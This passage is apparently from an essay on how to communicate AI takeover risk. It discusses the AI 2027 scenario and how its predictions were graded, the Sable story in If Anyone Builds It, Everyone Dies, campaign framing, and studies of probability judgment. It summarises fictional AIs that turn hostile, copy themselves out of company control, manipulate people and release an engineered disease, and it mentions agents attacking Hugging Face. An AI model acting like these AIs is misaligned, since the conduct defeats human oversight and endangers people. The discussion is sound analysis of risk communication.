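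Some readers called it science fiction. When the writer Jasmine Sun raised this with Kokotajlo, he answered that most fiction tries to entertain or prove a point, while he had tried to guess what would actually happen. He said Alexander's rewriting did make it more entertaining, but the events were still the team's best guess. This is a fair account of the team's intentions, but readers who have only the text may not be able to tell a sincere guess from a well-researched thriller.

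### A year in the title

The date in the title strongly influenced how people read the scenario. Lifland says that more readers than he expected focused on the timing, and that some were annoyed to learn 2027 wasn't the median estimate, the year by which the authors thought superhuman AI was as likely as not to arrive. Kokotajlo and Lifland had explained in the first footnote that 2027 was roughly the single year they thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ because the chance that superhuman AI takes decades makes the median later without changing which year is most likely. Alexander's announcement, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

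The date also reflects Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing in early 2024, which was about 2027. His median had slipped to 2028 by publication, but moving the story's events by a year or two would have meant rewriting most of it, so the team left them alone. They kept the single leading company for a similar reason, although the race was already getting closer. A long story with many connected parts is slow to correct, so its readers may be arguing with a view that the authors have partly abandoned.

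The authors spent months clearing this up. In November 2025 they added a note to the front page saying they didn't know exactly when such AI would arrive. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to produce the scenario, published a post on how its forecasts had changed, to correct "common misunderstandings". Journalists had also been reporting Lifland's estimates as Kokotajlo's, even though the graphs had Lifland's name beside them.

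Readers are mostly right to score *AI 2027* as a forecast. It gives its goal as “predictive accuracy” and invites people to check the results. But some parts were written with much more confidence than others. Lifland describes OpenBrain's safety techniques as an existence proof, not a prediction. In the post that launched *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo hoped only that the story would “rhyme with reality”. Press coverage reflected this mixture. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls the work a “forecast” in its headline and a “detailed fictional scenario” in the text.

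Suppose a speaker tells this story to a senator in 2025 and superhuman AI hasn't arrived by 2028. The senator may conclude that the whole warning was false, even though only the schedule was wrong. Speakers can reduce this risk by giving a range of years first, but people will probably remember the title better than the range.

### Grading the predictions

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of the scenario with what had happened. They estimated the pace of progress on each numerical prediction and found that, overall, reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's speed. They judged most of the descriptive predictions, such as AI agents that look impressive but bungle tasks, to be on pace.

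| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of software repair, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors averaged by category because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of when AI will become dangerous than AI's abilities are. They also found that an error in one of their original graphs greatly affected the result for programming tasks. The length of task that AI could handle had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the curve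 they first published, but at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve.

They then used the result to adjust the schedule. The scenario puts the rise from automated programming to superintelligence in 2027, between about 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace these become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their personal forecasts moved about too. According to FutureSearch, both men drifted towards later dates during 2025 and then back again in early 2026.

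This is a good record for a story that many people had dismissed as fantasy, even allowing for self-grading. But it covers the least disputed part of the story. *AI 2027* describes its forecasts through 2026 as much better grounded than the later ones, because they mostly extend existing trends. Nothing in the 2025 chapters involves an AI seizing control. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong similarly argued that test scores and revenue can be graded rigorously, while claims about whether a model shares human aims can't. AI progress could match the scenario month for month and still produce an Agent-4 that does what OpenBrain wants.

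### The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares put their story in the middle of the book, after six chapters arguing that companies grow AI systems without understanding them, that such systems will end up with aims nobody chose, and that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. The next three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable gets copies of itself out of the company's control, makes money, manipulates people and releases an engineered disease, which leaves the survivors increasingly dependent on AI. The rest of the book is about what to do.

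*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the Sable story as one way extinction could happen, and doesn't predict that it will happen that way. The introduction treats the date and the route as hard calls and the outcome as an easy one. The story is therefore an illustration, and a flaw in it doesn't refute anything in the first six chapters. But it also gives readers who already rejected those chapters no new reason to accept them.

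Readers who argued about the book online often disputed its premises. One said that very intelligent people don't run the world now, so an even more intelligent machine might not either, and officials could ignore its advice. Another accepted that persuasion is a kind of intelligence but asked how an AI would become so good at it, since it could practise only as fast as it could try to manipulate real people. A third doubted that many copies of one AI would act as a team, because two copies of Stockfish will play against each other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did work together, though only to pass a test. These objections would apply equally to a version of the book without a story.

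Trippenbach and colleagues criticise the title's message. They think a warning that everyone will die grabs attention but then triggers people's defences against thinking about death, so most of the public dismisses it. This criticism, too, is not about the Sable story. The praise Soares collected before publication was for the whole book, so it doesn't help to judge the story either.

Because the book treats the date as hard to predict, nobody can say in 2028 that Sable is behind schedule. This avoids the trouble over *AI 2027*'s title, but the story also can't earn the kind of credit *AI 2027* got for its revenue forecast.

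### Naming the step that fails

Defenders of complete stories reply that errors are useful because skeptics can point to them. If a speaker says only that a superintelligence would find a way, a skeptic can't tell which assumption to dispute. By contrast, *My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes a specific event, the biological attack in the race ending, which it calls far from a "slam-dunk". It argues that the scenario gives one side the powers of advanced AI but leaves the other with today's defences, when people would have AI-designed defences too.

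If this objection applies only to the attack, it doesn't prevent the takeover, which has already happened by then. Lifland himself thinks it less than 50% likely that a hostile AI in control would kill everyone. The point about defences also challenges the takeover itself, because people with capable AI on their side might have stopped Agent-4 in 2027. The authors would answer that in their story the AI systems running the defences are hostile too. That answer depends on OpenBrain being well ahead of its American rivals, and the authors' own grading found that the real race was closer. Lifland isn't sure that more companies would help much, since the government might still rely on one favorite, or the AI systems might cooperate with each other. Still, the critic and the authors now have a definite question to argue about, which most arguments over takeover don't produce.

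By writing the story, the authors also learned that they couldn't come up with a believable ending in which humanity had plenty of time to make AI safe. They had wanted this as a second, hopeful ending, but they couldn't find a realistic way for the United States and China to slow down for long. In the "slowdown" ending they published, people gain only a few months and are lucky that this is enough. The difficulty is evidence of how the authors see politics, and a diplomat might have found a way out that they missed.

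*AI 2027* supports some of its assumptions much better than others. Its authors had forecasts for computing power, the arrival of automated programming and the speed of progress after that, but nothing comparable for whether the AI would turn out hostile. They listed goals the AI might have and picked one, to which Lifland remembers giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. When asked how they decided that the AI would be misaligned at all, he said most of the team probably held that view already. A skeptic who doubts this premise will find it stated clearly, with a detailed account of how the hostility might develop, but the timeline models and wargames add little support for it.

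The authors also hoped that critics would write rival stories, and offered prizes for the best ones. A few people did, but Lifland found the results less exciting than he'd hoped. He does recommend one by Steven Veld, a researcher he was mentoring, in which several AI companies compete closely. Writing a rival story takes much more work than pointing to a bad step, because the critic has to replace that step and work out everything that would follow. Skeptics who expect AI to remain a normal technology may also see little reason to write a story without dramatic events.

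## Leading with harms people already see

Even a takeover scenario with no weak steps can fail to move listeners. The most common reason Americans gave for rejecting the 2023 extinction statement was that other priorities matter more, and explaining how a takeover could happen doesn't address that objection. Some campaigners therefore want to start with harms people already see, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children, and to mention takeover later or not at all.

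*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach and colleagues, argues for leading with harms people already see. They think policy depends on salience, which is how high the public ranks an issue among its concerns. When salience is low, lobbyists and officials decide policy, and the authors expect them to favour the AI industry. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. If these findings are right, many people already worry about AI but have no strong reason to press politicians about it.

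The paper also examines Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had been confiding in a chatbot. The paper acknowledges that search volumes rise and fall with the news and don't predict lasting mobilization. The data also end long before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so they can't show how the public reacts to an incident like that.

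They would lead with jobs and relationships. In the Seismic survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI. The authors think most people see AI as one of several forces making life more pressured and less stable, so a campaign can build on an existing grievance.

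### Three barriers to an extinction warning

According to Trippenbach and colleagues, three features of human psychology make people unreceptive to extinction warnings. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. They take this idea from terror management theory, which holds that awareness of death causes deep anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their culture's values and their self-esteem. They object to the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on these grounds. They suspect that people who work on AI safety are unusually able to hear such a message and act on it, which would make them poor judges of how others will take it.

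The second barrier is a poor grasp of exponential growth. Suppose an AI ability doubles every four months. In three years it doubles nine times and becomes 512 times as large. Someone who sees it go from 1 to 2 and expects it to gain another 1 every four months will predict 10. The authors cite experiments in which even highly educated people who knew about this error made it.

Trouble understanding exponential growth is a barrier only for scenarios that depend on rapid growth, such as an AI that keeps improving itself. A speaker can describe gradual disempowerment without any exponential curve. Explaining skepticism this way also assumes that the growth will happen. A skeptic may understand exponential growth well and still expect slow experiments and scarce factories to hold AI back.

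The third barrier is that AI takeover has no connection to most people's lives. Any parent can imagine losing a child, but being killed by nanomachines is outside everyone's experience. This explanation is plausible, but the research behind it is mainly about memory, and shows that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. People can remember a message without contacting a politician about it. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that avoidance of death or lack of personal reference affects how people respond to warnings about AI.

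### Do thoughts of death make people defensive?

The first barrier is the most serious of the three, because it implies that an extinction warning could make people resist the message. It is also the one psychologists have tested most.

In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something like dental pain. After a few minutes of an unrelated task, they all read an essay that criticises their country and rate its author. Terror management theory predicts that those who wrote about death will judge the author more harshly, because they are defending their culture. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports that an older meta-analysis of 277 experiments found a moderate average effect (*r* = 0.35).

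Treger and colleagues ran five studies and couldn't reproduce the effect. In the first, with 203 participants, people who had written about death rated the essay's author 3.55 out of 7 on average, and the others gave 3.56. The pooled effect across the five studies did not differ significantly from zero.

Larger attempts also failed. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, ran a classic terror management experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants, partly to test whether help from the original researchers would make it work. It failed with or without their help. Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, reanalysed the data in many ways, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect, rather than being inconclusive. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two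 more failures, with 101 participants in Norway and 784 in the United States. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, had no success with 128 volunteers either.

Two biases could explain why hundreds of earlier experiments found the effect: journals prefer positive results, and researchers can analyse their data in several ways and report whichever gives a positive result. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, examined 64 results on one version of the theory, in which thoughts of death strengthen whatever social norm a person has in mind. The average effect was *g* = 0.34, about a third of a standard deviation. Different corrections for these biases gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15.

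A large test supported part of the theory. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had 3,447 students in 11 countries write about death or dental pain. Some students, chosen at random, then completed words with missing letters, such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Among these students, those who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six, than those who had written about dental pain. So writing about death can make people think about death slightly more. But according to the theory, people also suppress such thoughts at first, and the thoughts return after a delay. Rife and colleagues found the opposite, with more death-related words immediately after the writing task than later.

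All these experiments concern a person's own death, with one exception. In their first study, Treger and colleagues asked 47 people to write about all human life suddenly ending. They found no significant difference between this group and those who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family. One of their regressions suggested that thinking about the end of the world made people harsher towards the essay's author than thinking about their own death, but the result was barely significant and the group was small.

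Even if the effect is real, it might not weaken a warning about AI. The theory predicts people will defend the values they already hold, and those may include distrust of technology companies. In the Seismic survey, 42% of people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. A reminder of death might make the distrustful group more supportive of regulation.

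The authors' best example also fits badly with this barrier, because the story that drew so much public interest was about a teenager's death. They could reply that reading about someone else's death is different from hearing that you will die, but then the size of the danger matters less than how a speaker describes it. Extinction came last among the six themes in their message test, so something about it may well put people off, but the evidence that it is fear of death is poor.

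### Giving frightened people something to do

Research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by frightening people, is closer to what campaigners do. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis of fear-appeal experiments, *Appealing to Fear*, found that these messages generally change attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and identified no circumstances in which they backfired. The messages worked better when they also told people that they could take the recommended action and that it would help.

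This suggests that warnings about extinction from superintelligence might instead fail because they often come with no remedy, or with one that only a government can carry out. A warning about smoking, by contrast, has an obvious remedy that the smoker controls. Asking listeners to do something specific, such as urging their representative to support a named bill, might help more than changing the subject to jobs. But listeners also have to believe that doing it would make a difference, which is harder with extinction than with cigarettes.

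Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found a similar pattern with climate change in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They gave people an article about global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Among people who strongly believed that the world is fair, the dire version increased doubt about global warming, but the version with solutions didn't. They argued that the mass suffering of innocent people contradicts the belief in a fair world, and that doubting the science removes the contradiction.

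Dire messages can therefore backfire, but this happened among people with a particular belief, and the remedy was to offer solutions while still talking about global warming. The finding supports changing extinction messages more than abandoning them.

### *The Day After*

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward example for Trippenbach and colleagues. They list it among films that have mobilized the public, but acknowledge in a footnote that it dealt with an existential threat that might seem abstract.

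They answer that nuclear war was not remote from people's experience in 1983. Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and schoolchildren had seen the pictures. Many millions of people had also lived through the Second World War, when bombing burned cities across Europe and Asia. Viewers could therefore relate the film to real events, which they can't do with an AI takeover.

This is a reasonable reply to the objection about personal reference, although few American viewers had been in a bombed city, and those under 40 had no real memory of the war. It doesn't address the first barrier. If reminders of death make people dismiss a warning, a film about mass death should have failed whether or not it felt familiar.

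The reply also implies that the third barrier can weaken over time. As more people hear of AI systems breaking into real companies, those who warn about loss of control will have real examples to point to. The Hugging Face attack is a much weaker example than Hiroshima, since it killed nobody and most people never noticed any effect. A takeover story about ordinary people in a familiar town might still give audiences some of the connection that these events lack.

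### Does worry about jobs lead to action?

The case for leading with jobs needs evidence that hearing about job losses makes people act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024.

Some participants read no political message. The rest read one of three short speeches by a fictional politician. The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic speech warned of fewer jobs and lower wages while "tech tycoons" profited, and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about their speech correctly before they could continue.

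They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and why. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches, or decline to sign any. Among those who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives each speech's difference from that group in percentage points.

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
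|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The finding in the paper's subtitle, that politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential", comes from the optimistic and balanced speeches. The pessimistic speech, which is closest to the campaign Trippenbach and colleagues want, made people more likely to want intervention but did not clearly change their willingness to sign. Allowing for sampling error, its effect on signing could be anything from a fall of about two points to a rise of about three.

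The pessimistic speech may have had so little effect for several reasons. Everyone had answered questions about robots, AI and employment before reading a speech, so even the comparison group was already thinking about jobs. About two-thirds of that group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so the pessimistic speech repeated what many people already believed. It also contained a promise that a politician would deal with the problem, which may have made a petition seem unnecessary.

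Trippenbach and colleagues similarly report that people in their focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a serious problem for a campaign about jobs, because workers can respond to the warning by retraining without putting any pressure on a government.

The experiment also suggests that when job messages work, it may not be because they make people fear for their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between the speeches in how likely people thought they were to lose their own job, so the pessimistic speech probably did not affect opinion that way. It seems to have made people worry more about the country's workers than about themselves.

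People over 65 may be an exception, since the pessimistic speech raised their willingness to sign by 6.7 points. But the researchers looked at many subgroups, and some will show an effect by chance. Saying yes in a survey is also easier than signing. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did so on the website. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, the speeches no longer had any detectable effect on policy views.

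These results don't prove that jobs are the wrong theme. The experiment didn't compare the speeches with messages about extinction or children, and people may worry more about AI and work now than they did in 2024. One short speech is also weak evidence of what a campaign could do over several years. Still, campaigners can't assume that people who agree with them about jobs will act.

### From chatbot rules to control of AI

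If the campaign does mobilize people, Trippenbach and colleagues think the rules they win could reduce the risk of takeover. In their theory of change, separate groups complain about separate harms until politicians face "policy demand". The resulting laws can go beyond the harms that prompted the complaints. They compare this to environmental policy, where worries about air quality, wildlife and energy security merged into one lasting agenda.

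Their main example is suicide linked to chatbots. To prevent it, a government might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for harm, and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers and staff to look for more dangerous behaviour.

This would help if the rules were broad enough. An auditor with a legal right to inspect a company's models could check both how they talk to teenagers and whether they try to evade oversight. But testing for one reveals little about the other. A chatbot could respond perfectly to a distressed child and still break into other companies' computers when its developer runs it as an agent. A law about products on sale might also miss systems that a company uses only internally, and the takeover in *AI 2027* begins with such a system.

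Jobs are a worse starting point for this purpose, and the authors give no comparable example of a job-protection law that would make AI easier to control. Battiston and colleagues offered participants nine policies, including a tax on robots, a higher minimum income, retraining and better unemployment benefits. The policy closest to AI safety was stronger regulation of AI and social media, which the survey described in terms of privacy, data collection and face recognition. All nine could become law without anyone testing whether an AI system would resist its operators. A jobs campaign could also ask for audits for dangerous behaviour, but it would have to explain how they relate to employment.

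The authors accept much of this. They warn that a campaign could stall at age limits, parental controls or content warnings, which might calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with larger risks. They argue that campaigners must present each harm as a sign of a wider failure to govern AI and keep pushing after the first law passes. They call public mobilization over everyday harms necessary but not sufficient. The environmental comparison supports that caution, since many countries passed laws against smog decades before they did much about carbon dioxide.

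### Would this be concealment?

If a campaign's organizers talk about children because they fear AI takeover, they give people reason to question their motives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* is public, so an industry lobbyist could cite it at a hearing, and parents who joined to protect their children might then feel used. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that opponents could call their campaign a moral panic, but they don't directly answer the separate charge that it hides its motives.

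In their defence, they published the plan under their own names, and they treat the harms to workers and children as real. A group that cares about both child safety and AI takeover can honestly start with child safety if it would be willing to tell its supporters about the plan. A campaigner can do so by saying early on that the same inspections would help protect children now and might help people keep control of more powerful systems later.

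Their use of the availability heuristic raises another problem of honesty. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the authors acknowledge that a case like Adam Raine's can make such deaths seem more common than they are. They recommend telling these stories anyway, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who does this can mislead the audience with a true story. Saying how rare or uncertain the harm is would correct the false impression, but it would probably make the story less effective.

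The charge of concealment would do the most damage when the strategy is supposed to work. Once a bill on chatbots includes tests for hacking or for evading human control, a legislator will ask why a child-safety law needs them. The campaign will then have to explain to people who joined for another reason how an AI could take control.

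## How detail and order change what people believe

Anyone explaining how an AI could take control must decide whether to describe a specific pathway and what to say first. Psychologists have studied both choices for decades, but with floods, diseases, elections and court cases instead of AI. Their results may therefore not apply to takeover scenarios, and some of them conflict.

### An invasion of Poland

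*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a July 1982 study in which 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probability of events in the following year. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other group considered a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations.

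An invasion plus a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension, because every future that contains both also contains the suspension. Yet the forecasters gave the suspension alone an average of 0.14% and the combination 0.47%, more than three times as much. The same thing happened with 245 students at the University of British Columbia. They gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

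This is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause had already happened. The correct calculation is

P(invasion and suspension) = P(invasion) × P(suspension given invasion).

The last term may be high, and people who start from it don't adjust down far enough to account for how unlikely the invasion is. A listener could make the same mistake with a takeover story. They could easily agree that an AI in control of the power grid could make demands, and forget how many things must go wrong before an AI controls it.

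Added detail has to explain the outcome to make it seem more likely. In another question, 58% of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to an unrelated man, only 29% of a new group made the mistake. So naming the company or describing the laboratory's layout probably does little to make a takeover story more believable, but giving a reason why the AI could get its way may help a lot.

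Tversky and Kahneman concluded from several problems that adding a cause or motive tends to raise an event's judged probability when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely by itself, and isn't something people would have thought of anyway. In one problem, students thought it more likely that a businessman had killed an employee when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Many listeners will find hacking a good and fairly likely explanation of how an AI could take over, but it may not raise their estimate because they have already thought of it. Few will have thought of nanotechnology, but a chemist will say that it is unlikely.

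### Which estimate was wrong?

The Istanbul result, usually taken as a warning against detailed scenarios, shows only that the two groups' estimates can't both be right. The forecasters who read about the invasion may have guessed too high because the story was persuasive, or those who read only about the suspension may have guessed too low because they didn't think of any way it could happen.

The same doubt applies when someone who dismisses AI takeover hears a hacking scenario and becomes more worried. We can't tell from the change in belief whether their earlier estimate was too low or the story misled them.

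Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can show an outcome is feasible, but object to using them as the main way to judge its probability. One reason is that people tend to overrate a plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps compared with an equally probable failure, which can happen in many ways that each seem unlikely. A takeover story describes a successful plan, while the skeptic usually replies that something would stop it, which is harder to tell as a story even when it is true.

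This is compatible with Yudkowsky's seemingly opposite complaint that long chains of premises make catastrophe look too improbable, because he was talking about people who assign a percentage to each stage and multiply. People might overestimate the probability of the same six events when they read them as a story, and underestimate it when they multiply.

One common reply is that people misunderstand the word "probability". To test this, Tversky and Kahneman offered students a bet on rolls of a die, without using the word. Among those playing for a real $25 prize, 65% chose a longer sequence that could come up only if a shorter one on offer also came up. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects instead that such errors can disappear when a question asks about frequencies, such as how many people out of 100. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's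 approach but much less with his wish to discredit the original findings. Gigerenzer's objection is of limited use to somebody talking about AI takeover, since there are no past cases to count.

A speaker can at least correct the error aloud. When 88 other students saw the correct reasoning about the die written out next to a tempting wrong argument, 76% accepted the correct reasoning. A similar explanation worked much less well for a question about a person's character. After telling a hacking story, a presenter could add that this exact story is less likely than takeover in general.

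### Listing the ways it could happen

What if the speaker gives several pathways? Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an answer in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is

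P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)],

where s stands for support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Listing particular ways in which H could happen ("unpacking" it) can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or make them take familiar ones more seriously. Either way s(H) goes up. Unpacking the alternative raises s(A) and lowers the answer.

As an invented example, suppose a listener's support is 1 for takeover and 9 for no takeover, so they give takeover a 10% chance. If a list of pathways doubles the support for takeover, their estimate rises to 2/11, or 18%. If a skeptic then lists the ways a takeover could fail and doubles the support for no takeover, the estimate falls back to 2/20, or 10%. On this theory, merely hearing Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories should make survival seem more likely, even though they want to put the burden of proof on skeptics.

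*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on experts. Fifty-nine doctors at Stanford read the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of two named illnesses and of "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others saw a list that also named three more illnesses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". Naming the three also cut the average estimate for gastroenteritis, one of the original two, from 31% to 16%.

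"An AI would find some way we haven't thought of" is the takeover version of "none of the above". If listeners treat it as the doctors treated that option, they will give it too little weight and give too much to whichever pathway the speaker named. A listener who has heard only about hacking may think hacking is most of the danger.

Speakers should also be careful about asking for estimates one pathway at a time. In Tel Aviv, 52 expert doctors read about a man who had just had a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year, living one to ten years, or living more than ten years. The four average estimates added up to 164% instead of 100%. A skeptic who politely gives a few percent each to hacking, a virus, blackmail and a robot army may never have believed the total the speaker gets by adding them up.

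Listing specific possibilities can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students in Toronto a description of a patient with fever and a headache. Every version said that many diagnoses were possible. When the description named only sinusitis, 20% of the students wanted a brain scan. When it also named four other conditions, 32% did. By analogy, an official who hears about five pathways might support broader precautions than one who hears about hacking and "many other methods".

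### When an example lowers the estimate

Under support theory, as Tversky and Koehler stated it, naming examples of an event should never make the event seem less likely. The experiments in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) contradicted this. Naming typical examples made no difference to the judged probability, and naming atypical ones lowered it. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", even though both phrases cover every disease.

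The clearest numbers come from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001). In it, 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States read short descriptions of people and judged how likely statements about them were. One description was of Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that she hated "some types of pets", others that she hated "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others that she hated "horses or some other types of pets". The table shows the average answers across all the descriptions.

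| What the question contained | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2 |
| A typical example (tarantulas) | 57.3 |
| An untypical example (horses) | 44.6 |
| No example, but students had just memorised a list with the typical one | 55.1 |
| No example, but students had just memorised a list with the untypical one | 55.0 |

This happens because people don't consider every kind of pet. They think of a few obvious ones, and an example in the question may replace these instead of adding to them. A weak replacement lowers the answer. Sloman and colleagues' experiments also confirmed the prediction that an untypical but strong replacement raises it.

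For a doubter, nanotechnology is like the horses. A speaker who says "an AI could build molecular machines, or use some other method" has covered every pathway, but the doubter may mainly judge how likely the machines are. The effect of mentioning a known method, such as hacking, is harder to predict because what counts as typical depends on what the listener already imagined. Someone who was already thinking of hackers would not change their estimate. Someone who was picturing an army of robots, and thought it ridiculous, might picture hackers instead and give a higher estimate.

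The last two rows matter for Bensinger's compromise, in which a speaker mentions nanotechnology without relying on it. Students who had just spent a minute memorising "horses" gave almost the same answer as those who had seen no example. The untypical example made the claim less believable only when it was part of the claim itself. This suggests, though only weakly, that "I also expect stranger things, but my argument doesn't need them" may do less harm than "through nanotechnology or some other means". A word on a memory list is much less distracting than a nanobot in a speech. The study also had only seven usable descriptions, and other examples might have produced different results.

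The variety of the examples seems to matter too. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai ran four experiments with 1,115 people in total, described in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. In one question, people estimated the chance that an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Another version listed Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki instead. Overall, people gave higher estimates when the examples were more varied, perhaps because varied examples remind them of more of Europe. In a pilot with 86 people, the average estimate for descriptions without examples fell between the other two, so a list of similar examples may be worse than no list. For an AI takeover scenario, hacking, bribery and an engineered virus are a more varied list than ransomware, stolen passwords and fake emails.

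### What people can picture

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In the first of two experiments in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 undergraduates imagined the result of the 1976 presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning were more inclined to expect him to win, and the same was true of those who imagined Gerald Ford winning.

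But the effect can reverse when something is hard to imagine. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985, reprinted 2012), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked people to imagine catching an illness. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms made the illness seem more likely, while struggling to imagine the hard ones made it seem less likely.

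This is the best psychological argument for starting with familiar means. Most people have lost access to an account or sat through a power cut, and can imagine something worse from there. Almost nobody can picture molecular machines spreading unnoticed through the air. The same reasoning suggests that asking doubters to work out for themselves how an AI might win could backfire. If nothing comes to mind, they may leave more confident that it can't be done.

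However, "easy to imagine" can mean easy to picture or easy to imagine really happening. Many people can easily picture a swarm of killer robots and still find the idea silly. In the illness experiment, participants imagined something that might happen to them, and they already knew that illnesses happen. People have to be able to imagine a takeover as a real event, and a vivid image may not be enough for that.

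### Small numbers and weak arguments

Adding weaker examples to a good one can make a case less persuasive, according to a 2012 paper by Kimberlee Weaver, Stephen Garcia and Norbert Schwarz on what they called the presenter's paradox. They argued that people who put together an offer assume every extra helps, while people who receive it form something closer to an average. In one of their examples, a large fine for littering seems harsher by itself than with two hours of community service added. Someone writing a takeover message is in the presenter's position. They know the hacking example is good and see the nanobots as a bonus, but including the nanobots could make the message less convincing to the audience.

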